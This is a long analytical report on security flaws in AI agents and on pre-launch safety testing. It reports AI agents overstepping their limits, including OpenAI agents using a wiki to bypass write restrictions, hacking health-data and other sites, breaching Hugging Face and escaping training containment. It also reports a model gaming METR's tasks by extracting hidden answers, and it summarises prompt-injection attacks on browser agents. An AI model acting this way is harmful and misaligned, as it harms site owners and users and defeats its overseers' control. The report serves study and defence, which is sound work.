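OpenClaw is also the clearest case of criminals moving as fast as researchers. Users extend the assistant with "skills", add-on packages that anyone can publish. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills between 27 January and 1 February, many posing as cryptocurrency trading systems or social media tools. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*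 covered a hacker's demonstration of the same weak point that week.

Counts of the malicious skills vary by source and date. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites one firm that documented 341 and another that found harmful code in about 17% of the skills it analysed. Installing a skill gives it the assistant's full authority, including access to files, the command line and stored passwords, so the attackers only had to persuade people to install one and did not need Ethiack's flaw.

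Evidence of real attacks using the flaw itself is lacking. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official catalogue entry, listed only a proof of concept on 3 February, so working attack code existed but no known attack had used it.

### Browser agents in 2026

Researchers kept finding flaws in the older browser agents beyond the first weeks after launch. In June 2026 LayerX published a test of six products: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma, and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. A malicious page was disguised as a game, and the agent treated handing over the user's secrets as the way to win. The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reports that the technique worked on all six.

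LayerX told all six vendors about the problem between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Android Authority, OpenAI fixed it in Atlas, and Anthropic attempted a fix that LayerX says failed. Perplexity closed the report without changing anything, and the other three companies had not answered after five months or more. These are LayerX's descriptions, and a vendor might dispute them. But the missing replies suggest that a private report does little good when a company has nobody to handle it.

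Also in June, a team at the University of Washington examined whether browser agents weaken the same-origin policy, the long-standing rule that stops one website from reading what another has open in the same browser. The rule prevents a shopping site from reading a bank page, for example. Four of the seven agents studied created ways around it. The team successfully attacked Atlas, using one site to steal information from another embedded in it, and found the conditions for similar attacks in Comet, Claude for Chrome and Google's Gemini in Chrome.

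That result is more worrying than another successful injection. Browser makers have relied on this rule for decades, and an agent that carries information between sites can bypass it even if the browser's own code has no mistakes. Atlas was about eight months old when the research appeared, and OpenAI had been hardening it against prompt injection since at least December.

Two reports in July concerned more conventional weaknesses. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome. Another extension in the same browser could trigger some of Claude's built-in tasks and make it read the user's email, documents and calendar, because Claude's extension didn't check whether a click had come from the user. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. The victim had to have a malicious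 extension installed already, which makes the attack harder than sending an email. But checking where a click comes from is standard software practice and has nothing to do with the model.

The other July report was about ChatGPT's workspace agents, which companies build to do office tasks. On 24 July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* that a single phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents inside a victim's workspace.

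In August, Zenity gave a broader demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity took over five agents using ordinary content such as emails and calendar invitations: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. The demonstration included Comet again six months after Perplexity's fix for local files, which would be expected if that fix had blocked one consequence of prompt injection without addressing the cause.

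### Muse since September

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can also control a linked phone, on 8 September 2026. The same day, it published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), its own account of the agent's safety, so it had thought about security before the launch.

Thirteen days later, Patrick Wardle, a Mac security specialist formerly of the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in the Mac app. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that malicious software already running on the computer could steal the token that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to get the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day by removing an undocumented setting from the public version.

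Muse gives an attacker who can already run software on someone's Mac partial control of a phone as well, and Meta evidently thought this worth an immediate fix. Such an attacker can do plenty of harm without Muse, and Google had dismissed a comparable report about Antigravity for that reason.

The published description of the next flaw mentions no such precondition. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story from 27 September, says that an outside researcher had used Meta's bug bounty to report a way into a user's dedicated virtual machine. Meta strengthened its safety warning. The researcher reported the flaw privately at some point in the first 19 days, so this report could predate Wardle's.

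The most serious-sounding finding took the longest to surface. On 24 November, 77 days after launch, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported that the security firm NebuSec had linked several flaws so that one malicious web page could expose a user's private chats. Evidently, the first flaw found after a launch can need special conditions to exploit, while one that needs almost none surfaces much later. The first finding determines the time to discovery, although the later one may matter more to users.

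### EchoLeak and the slow discoveries

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents, went on general sale to businesses on 1 November 2023. In January 2025, about fourteen months later, researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw they called EchoLeak. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak information from the recipient's files without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, and the finding became public in June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

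Before EchoLeak, Rehberger had published another way to steal personal data through Copilot, in August 2024. Even so, a flaw as serious as EchoLeak survived more than a year of use by large companies with their own security teams, probably in part because it was hard to find. The attack had to get past several protections that Microsoft had built to stop attacks of this kind. Copilot was also a business product, so fewer independent researchers could sign up and try it.

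Copilot barely met NIST's definition of an agent at the time, since it mostly looked up documents and answered questions. But it had the same risky combination of capabilities as a browser agent.

### Ten launches compared

The table below gives each product's earliest serious flaw with a usable date, except for Copilot, where it gives EchoLeak. "Or fewer" marks cases where only a publication or report date is known. Claude's file feature, which lets the chatbot run code and create documents, is where Rehberger first found the opening that later reappeared in Cowork. For Claude in Chrome, the count starts with the limited pilot, and LayerX's report could have come at any time in a four-month window.

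| Product and company | Launch | Flaw | Days to discovery | Days from report to fix | Found by | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Microsoft) | 1 November 2023 | EchoLeak: data theft by email | About 430 to 460 | About four months | Aim Labs | None |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 25 June 2025 | Silent running of an attacker's commands | 2 | 28 | Tracebit | None |
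| Comet (Perplexity) | 9 July 2025 | Account takeover through page text | 16 | First attempt 2, never confirmed complete | Brave | None |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 August 2025 (pilot) | Theft of secrets through a fake game | 36 to 158 | Attempted fix failed, says LayerX | LayerX | None |
| Claude's file feature (Anthropic) | 9 September 2025 | File theft through Anthropic's own servers | 46 | No date published | Rehberger | None |
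| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 21 October 2025 | Clipboard replaced with a malicious link | 2 or fewer | No date published | Social media user | None |
| Antigravity (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Persistent backdoor | 1 | None recorded by 8 December 2025 | Mindgard | None |
| OpenClaw (open source) | 24 November 2025 | Takeover through a web page | 63 | 2 | Ethiack | Not of this flaw, but criminals spread malicious skills |
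| Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | 12 January 2026 | File theft, inherited | 2 or fewer | Fixed by May 2026 | PromptArmor | None |
| Muse (Meta) | 8 September 2026 | Theft of the agent's login token by local malware | 13 or fewer | 1 or fewer | Wardle | None |

The median time to discovery is 14.5 days, halfway between the times for Muse and Comet. Times range from one day to about fifteen months. Removing any single row moves the median only to 13 or 16 days, and the uncertainty about Claude in Chrome does not affect it. Replacing Wardle's finding with the Muse bug bounty report, because Wardle's requires malware on the machine, would raise the median to at most 17.5 days.

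Few of these products were close to the two-week median, however. A serious flaw surfaced within two days in four of the ten, and took more than a month to surface in another four. OpenClaw is in the slower group only because it spent two months in obscurity. Cowork's two days and the file feature's 46 both measure how long the same inherited weakness took to surface.

The data on repair times are less complete, but they fit the distinction between bugs and model weaknesses. OpenClaw and Muse each had a specific piece of faulty code, which was fixed within about two days. Google fixed Gemini CLI in two days once it took the report seriously. Most of the cases without a clear end date are prompt injections.

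"None" in the last column means that no attack is publicly known. Some may have gone unnoticed, because a successful prompt injection can look like the user's own activity. In Zenity's version of the Comet attack, the agent sometimes showed no warning, so a victim would have had little reason to report anything.

These ten launches are also a skewed sample, because the table includes only products in which somebody found a flaw and published it. An agent that nobody has broken cannot appear, however long it has been available. Three rows are Anthropic products and two are Google products, while hundreds of smaller vendors have none. LayerX found the same weakness in Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, which drew much less attention than Atlas.

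A fair estimate would start from a list of agents drawn up before anyone knew which had flaws, such as the one in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, and follow each for the same length of time. It would count any agent with no flaw found by the end as having lasted at least that long. The median time to discovery would very likely be longer than two weeks. The table can show that discovery within days is common among well-known agents, but not how common it is among agents in general.

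### When the agent itself does the harm

Harmful conduct by OpenAI's agents took much longer to become public than most of these product flaws. The agents took unauthorised actions while working on tasks OpenAI had given them, with no attacker involved.

In May 2026 a group of agents doing timed web searches began posting on a small German programming wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that their environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki as a message board and continued after its administrator began deleting their pages. The restricted environment suggests that this was an internal training or testing run, not a released product.

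The public learned of this in early September, at least three months after it began. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. The wiki's administrator had noticed the strange pages much earlier, but it took months for the public to learn whose agents had written them.

In a similar case in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a system in June that held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public information and gained write access to file servers. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, ten to fifteen weeks after the breach, and the government made it public on 23 September. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) gives these dates. It is less clear than in the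 wiki case whether the agent was a released product or an internal model.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies AI oversight, published a report on the same day as the Australian announcement. Transluce found that OpenAI agents had also attacked the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a crime statistics office in New South Wales, the data platform Data USA and a digital library at the University of New Mexico. It had strong evidence of similar activity as early as March, and weaker evidence from November 2025. OpenAI had not disclosed any suspicious activity from that period. If the strong evidence is right, about six months passed before the public knew about the activity.

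*OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) describes agents looking for security holes during routine work. Transluce found that they turned to hacking when they couldn't get the information they were looking for from a site's public pages. A test of whether a model will help a criminal would probably not reveal this behaviour, because nobody in these cases asked for anything criminal.

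Transluce connected the attacks on the health institute and Data USA to the same group of agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of that break-in, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*. Several models were running with reduced safeguards for a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. OpenAI's monitoring caught the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, about a week after it started.

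An internal model has no launch date, so the months here run from the conduct itself to public knowledge of it. The delay is long mainly because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, whereas a researcher can download Atlas and attack it the same afternoon. The owner of a website visited by an internal model sees only unusual traffic, while the company that ran the agent holds the records that would identify it and explain its task.

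OpenAI's staff evidently knew about the wiki well before the public did, but the company may not have noticed some of the activity that Transluce traced to March. On 18 August, OpenAI announced stricter controls on its unreleased models. Transluce found signs that similar activity continued until at least 16 September, including failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange.

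## What labs test before launch and how long they take

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before launching it in March 2023. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups now had only days to test the company's newest models. It cited eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was then about to launch o3, a model trained to reason before it answers.

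The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two complaints from the same report. OpenAI had committed to testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, which involves training a model further on custom data to bring out what it can do, but it had reportedly run such tests only on older, less capable models. Testers also worked on checkpoints, snapshots of a model still in development, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

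OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation addresses part of the complaint, because a program can run thousands of standard questions overnight. It helps less with the biological tests, which need custom data and outside experts.

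"Six months" and "days" also measure different things. The first is probably the length of the whole campaign, while the second is the time that particular testers got. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but did not state how long any of them had access.

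At least one outside group had longer to test o3 than the newspaper's report suggests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, spent 15 days on o3 and the smaller o4-mini by OpenAI's count, and three weeks by its own. METR still considered this a relatively short time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that it had used only simple agent software and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

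### About a week for most outside testers

The table below draws on miclchen's list of the access times that companies and testers have made public. An AI model did much of the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked the results. Among the testers, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies.

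| Model and launch | Tester | Documented time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruited from August 2022, access time not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 checkpoint |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About ten weeks before launch, then about six more | Several snapshots |
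| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | Not stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Pre-release checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Prompt injection red team | Two weeks | Not stated |
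| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft's AI red team | "Several weeks" | Several checkpoints |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week each | Early snapshot (UK AISI) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Pre-release checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red teaming | Not stated |
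| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints |

The table lists 15 tests with a stated length, excluding the vaguer entries. The median length of these 15 tests is seven days, and all of them date from September 2024 or later.

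Since then, some testing times have grown and others have shrunk. METR got more time with OpenAI's models after the Financial Times report than it usually had before. It had 6 and 12 days with OpenAI's two models in September 2024 and a week with GPT-4.5, then at least 15 days with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days and then to three working days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such tests. Among the models since the start of 2025, only GPT-5 comes close. METR first got access on 10 July, exactly 20 business days before the launch on 7 August, although its own work took three weeks.

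Testers can decline to give a formal assessment when they have too little time, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. This was more informative than a hurried verdict would have been, but a reader who sees only that Apollo had access before launch could easily assume that it had approved the model.

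These figures are rough. A tester who gets access a week before launch may have to finish in less than a week so that the company can read the results. The list also leaves out tests whose length nobody disclosed, which could have been longer or shorter. It covers only outside testers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment throughout a model's life, so the company's own staff may test for months before any outsider gets access.

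Every row also concerns a model rather than a finished agent. Even for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model behind a coding agent, METR was measuring the model's abilities. The prompt injection red team for GPT-5 came closest to testing for the kind of flaws that researchers found in Atlas and Comet, but none of the 18 entries records how long anyone spent attacking a finished browser or desktop agent before launch.

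### What outside testers get to see and publish

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, so in this case the tested model was the one people would use. OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to running the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (METR, 2026). METR does not state how long the test took.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

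The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these measurements robust, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement was reasonable, though it relied partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, as well as on the long-term trend.

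METR focused on capabilities and noted the model's bad behavior only in passing. This behavior mildly reassured METR, because OpenAI's ability to detect and report obvious cheating suggests that it would notice something worse. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR argues that a traditional pre-launch test cannot rule this out, because outsiders would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

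OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

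OpenAI offers to pay all of these assessors whatever they find, and some decline. METR takes no payment, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges free access and usage credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Free access is useful to a research group, and a company can withdraw it, so refusing a fee doesn't make METR fully independent.

In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. The company also published the areas assessors should cover and the principles they should follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles include allowing time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it, much like the coordinated disclosure that security researchers already practise.

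OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four groups on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. By her reading, only two of the four groups may talk to employees, and none can see the company's internal Slack messages.

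Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any OpenAI employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Von Arx's complaint seems fair to me given what "employee" means, but these groups can still see internal models and training processes that earlier outside testers mostly could not.

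### Thirty agents and what their makers disclose

Staufer and colleagues studied agents as products, and their index is the broadest record of what companies disclose about testing them. They used language models to find 95 initial candidates through web searches, and checked the list against three existing lists and with two experts on the Chinese market. An agent qualified if it was available to the public by 31 December 2025, suited to general tasks and usable without programming skills.

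An agent also had to be prominent. It met this test if it drew 10,000 web searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry groups and safety agreements. Thirty agents passed. Twelve work mainly through a chat window, 13 automate business tasks, and five operate a browser, computer or phone.

Seven of the researchers then recorded 45 facts about each agent from public material, and a second person checked every entry. The researchers did not attack or test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

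Safety testing was among the worst-documented subjects:

| What the index looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Third-party testing documented | 3 |
| A bug bounty or disclosure programme | 18 |
| Published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |

A system card is a developer's public report on the tests done on a model or product. The four agents with their own cards are OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In one case study, Staufer and colleagues count only ChatGPT Agent and the Google product, so the category is evidently somewhat unclear. None of the four is among the ten products whose early flaws the previous section dated.

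Safety entries were blank most often for business agents (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). Makers of business products tend to offer certificates of compliance with security standards instead. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but didn't publish the method or results.

A company with a blank entry may still have tested its agent. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" only when they had confirmed absence. They recorded only material about the agent itself, so a company could publish hundreds of pages on its model and still have a blank entry. A company can also leave much of its work unreported at launch, as OpenAI did with Atlas. Its security chief mentioned extensive red teaming the day after the browser came out, and the company described its automated attacker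 two months later.

Nine agents had published benchmark scores for capability, but only five had published any internal safety results. Not publishing safety results is weak evidence that a company has no impressive ones, since it would have good reason to publish them. Staufer and colleagues call this pattern a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles but are selective about the evidence. It could also reflect caution, because a detailed account of failed attacks might help an attacker find one that works.

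### Seven companies compared

Frameworks for catastrophic risk are much more common than documents about particular agents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers the twelve companies that published one after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. It scores how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, using 65 criteria adapted partly from aviation and nuclear power. Perplexity is the only company in the table below that is not among the twelve.

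| Company | System card for an agent, end of 2025 | Outside testing on record | Framework for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, Codex | METR, SecureBio and others | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI, CAISI | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Unnamed groups, for Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes |
| Microsoft | None in the index | None in the index | Yes |
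| Meta | None in the index | None in the index | Yes |
| xAI | None in the index | METR has had access | Yes |
| Perplexity | None found for Comet | None found for Comet | No |

The table is slightly unfair to Meta because its Muse agent launched, with a published account of its safety, more than eight months after the index closed. Meta and Google run bug bounties, and Microsoft and Perplexity have fixed flaws that outsiders reported, so these companies differ less in whether they have a way to receive reports than in what they publish before anyone has found a flaw.

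Comet has the largest gap between what the agent may do and what its maker discloses. Staufer and colleagues gave it the highest level of autonomy in the index because it works without asking for approval once a user gives it a task. Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection but no results for Comet. Prospective users therefore had no official attack success rate for the browser, which Brave and Zenity had both broken into by the end of 2025.

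An agent's own system card can also focus on dangers other than hijacking. Before launching ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited outside biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version that would answer any request. The experts judged how far it could help a novice make a biological weapon. They did not test whether a stranger's web page could hijack the agent.

### Gates between research, staff use and release

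OpenAI has tightened its internal checks since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before more of the company's staff could use it. The article is mostly an argument for new laws and does not specify what result would have kept Astra from wider use.

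OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes in more detail what such an evaluation can include. The company runs fixed sets of test scenarios, monitors models during training and staff use, and simulates deployment. It also uses adversarial auditing, in which testers look for bad behaviour. A known weakness of fixed scenarios is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

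In November, OpenAI set out its checks for every step from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them. A safety review covers both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release.

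During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These measures have failed once, on 20 September, when an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused its most capable models for eleven days, and it now has a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

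Staff use is a major step because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour. Before this step, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past work in Codex to see how the model tends to act. It also installs the misuse filters that the public version will have.

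For public release, OpenAI adds evaluations and runs an automated attacker against its most advanced models. It publishes a system card and reviews the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use. Outside testers also evaluate the most capable models.

Staff use is probably the best way to find harm that occurs without an attacker, because employees give the model long, real tasks. In an earlier case, OpenAI found failures this way that its existing evaluations had missed. Staff use is a weaker test of prompt injection, since colleagues rarely plant hostile instructions in each other's documents. The automated attacker is the pre-release step closest to what Brave or Zenity would do after release.

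OpenAI also wants to support these decisions with safety cases, which engineers in aviation and nuclear power have used for decades. A safety case argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an email agent, one claim might be that a hijacked agent cannot send a message without the user's approval. The company would have to show that ordinary code enforces the approval step and that testers failed to get around it. A reviewer could see which claims lacked evidence, which is hard to see in a list of test scores.

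OpenAI has not reached that standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour. It argues that, for now, companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and scoring.

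Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but it cannot block a launch on its own because the company's leadership can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the models at the centre of the Financial Times report, the group reviewed the test results and found that neither model reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The strictest conditions for release therefore did not apply to them.

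The *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires a written justification, which must include foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. But its definition of systemic risk covers severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An agent that leaks one person's inbox falls far below that threshold. The framework does not require a security review for such a flaw, though OpenAI may well have a separate one that would catch it.

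Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google's is its Frontier Safety Framework. Like OpenAI's, both are based on the idea that a model with more dangerous capabilities needs stronger safeguards. NPR reports that Anthropic has also said it will bring in embedded evaluators. These measures would not necessarily have caught the flaws in Antigravity or Cowork, which are matters for a product security review. The companies publish much less about how they conduct those reviews.

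## How much a fixed period of testing can find

A security review of fixed length can miss flaws that attacks exploit only occasionally. Suppose a company tests an agent by trying to hijack it 1,000 times. If one attack in 500 succeeds on average, there is still about a 14% chance that all 1,000 attempts will fail.

### What a clean result leaves open

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with n failures. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

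If all 1,000 attacks in a test fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.3%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success in at least 95% of such tests. At that bound, attackers would succeed about 3,000 times in a million attempts, and a popular agent that reads email and web pages might well face a million. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million attacks without a success.

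The rule also assumes that the test attempts resemble what attackers will try. Testers often think of a few attacks and then reword each one many times. If 1,000 attempts come from 20 ideas and the wording makes little difference, the test gives about as much information as 20 attempts, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

Attackers who learn from each failure and change their next attempt are a bigger problem. Their attempts aren't independent, because their chance of success rises as they learn, and they can repeat whatever works. Testers can infer very little about such an attacker's next attempt from a thousand failed attacks on a fixed list, and adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't help much.

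*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much adapting to a defence helps attackers. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

For each defence, the team picked the attack method it thought most likely to work. In one method, a language model proposed variations on an attack, a program scored them, and the best became the starting point for the next round. In another, the team trained the attacking model through reinforcement learning. The team also tried methods that use the target model's internal calculations, and ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

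Over 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two of the defences are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted content. On a standard set of fixed attacks, success rates against these two were as low as 1%, but the adaptive search raised both above 95%. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most effective of four filters still let through 71% of attacks.

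These attackers had large computing budgets, and when they attacked filters they could see how confident each filter was, which an ordinary outsider usually cannot. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results are strong evidence that the original near-zero scores came from weak attacks, but they don't show how many days a stranger with a normal account would need to break a defence.

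### Twenty testers and two thousand outsiders

The simplest model of a review assumes that testers find a given flaw at a constant average rate per tester-day, which is one person working for one day. With effort measured in tester-days, the chance of finding the flaw is 1 − exp(−effort × rate). The exponential term is the chance of missing it, which shrinks by the same proportion with each extra tester-day.

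The table covers a flaw that takes 400 tester-days to find on average. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real product.

| Who is looking | Tester-days | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 20 testers for 10 days | 200 | 39% |
| 20 testers for 20 days | 400 | 63% |
| 20 testers for 60 days | 1,200 | 95% |
| 2,000 outsiders for one day | 2,000 | 99% |

Doubling the review helps a lot, but the company's 20 testers would have to work for 100 days to match the outsiders' first day.

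The result depends heavily on how productive each group is. The company's testers can read the source code and the agent's logs, so each might do the work of five outsiders, which would give the ten-day review a 92% chance of finding the flaw. Most outsiders, however, are only curious. If each does a tenth of a professional's work, together they have a 39% chance of finding the flaw on the first day and a 95% chance by the end of the sixth. The general pattern holds under either assumption, but outsiders could easily take up to a week to find the flaw instead of a day.

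### Many flaws, most of them hard to find

A real product has many flaws, and some are much harder to find than others. Suppose an agent has 10 easy flaws that each take 40 tester-days to find on average, 10 medium ones that take 400, and 100 hard ones that take 40,000. Even the shortest review in the table finds nearly all the easy flaws, so they hardly matter.

| Review before launch | Medium flaws left | Hard flaws left | Flaws that 2,000 outsiders find on day one |
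|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tester-days | 6.1 | 99.5 | 10.9 |
| 400 tester-days | 3.7 | 99.0 | 8.5 |
| 2,000 tester-days | 0.1 | 95.1 | 4.7 |

Testers find about 14 flaws in the first 200 tester-days and only three in the next 200, so the work soon starts to look unproductive even though more than 100 flaws remain. A review ten times as long removes practically all the medium flaws, but the outsiders would still have about a 99% chance of finding at least one flaw on the first day, because each of the 95 hard flaws has a 5% chance of surfacing.

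Software engineers studied the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered whether testing could show that flight-control software fails less than once in a billion hours. Testing cannot show this in practice, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years.

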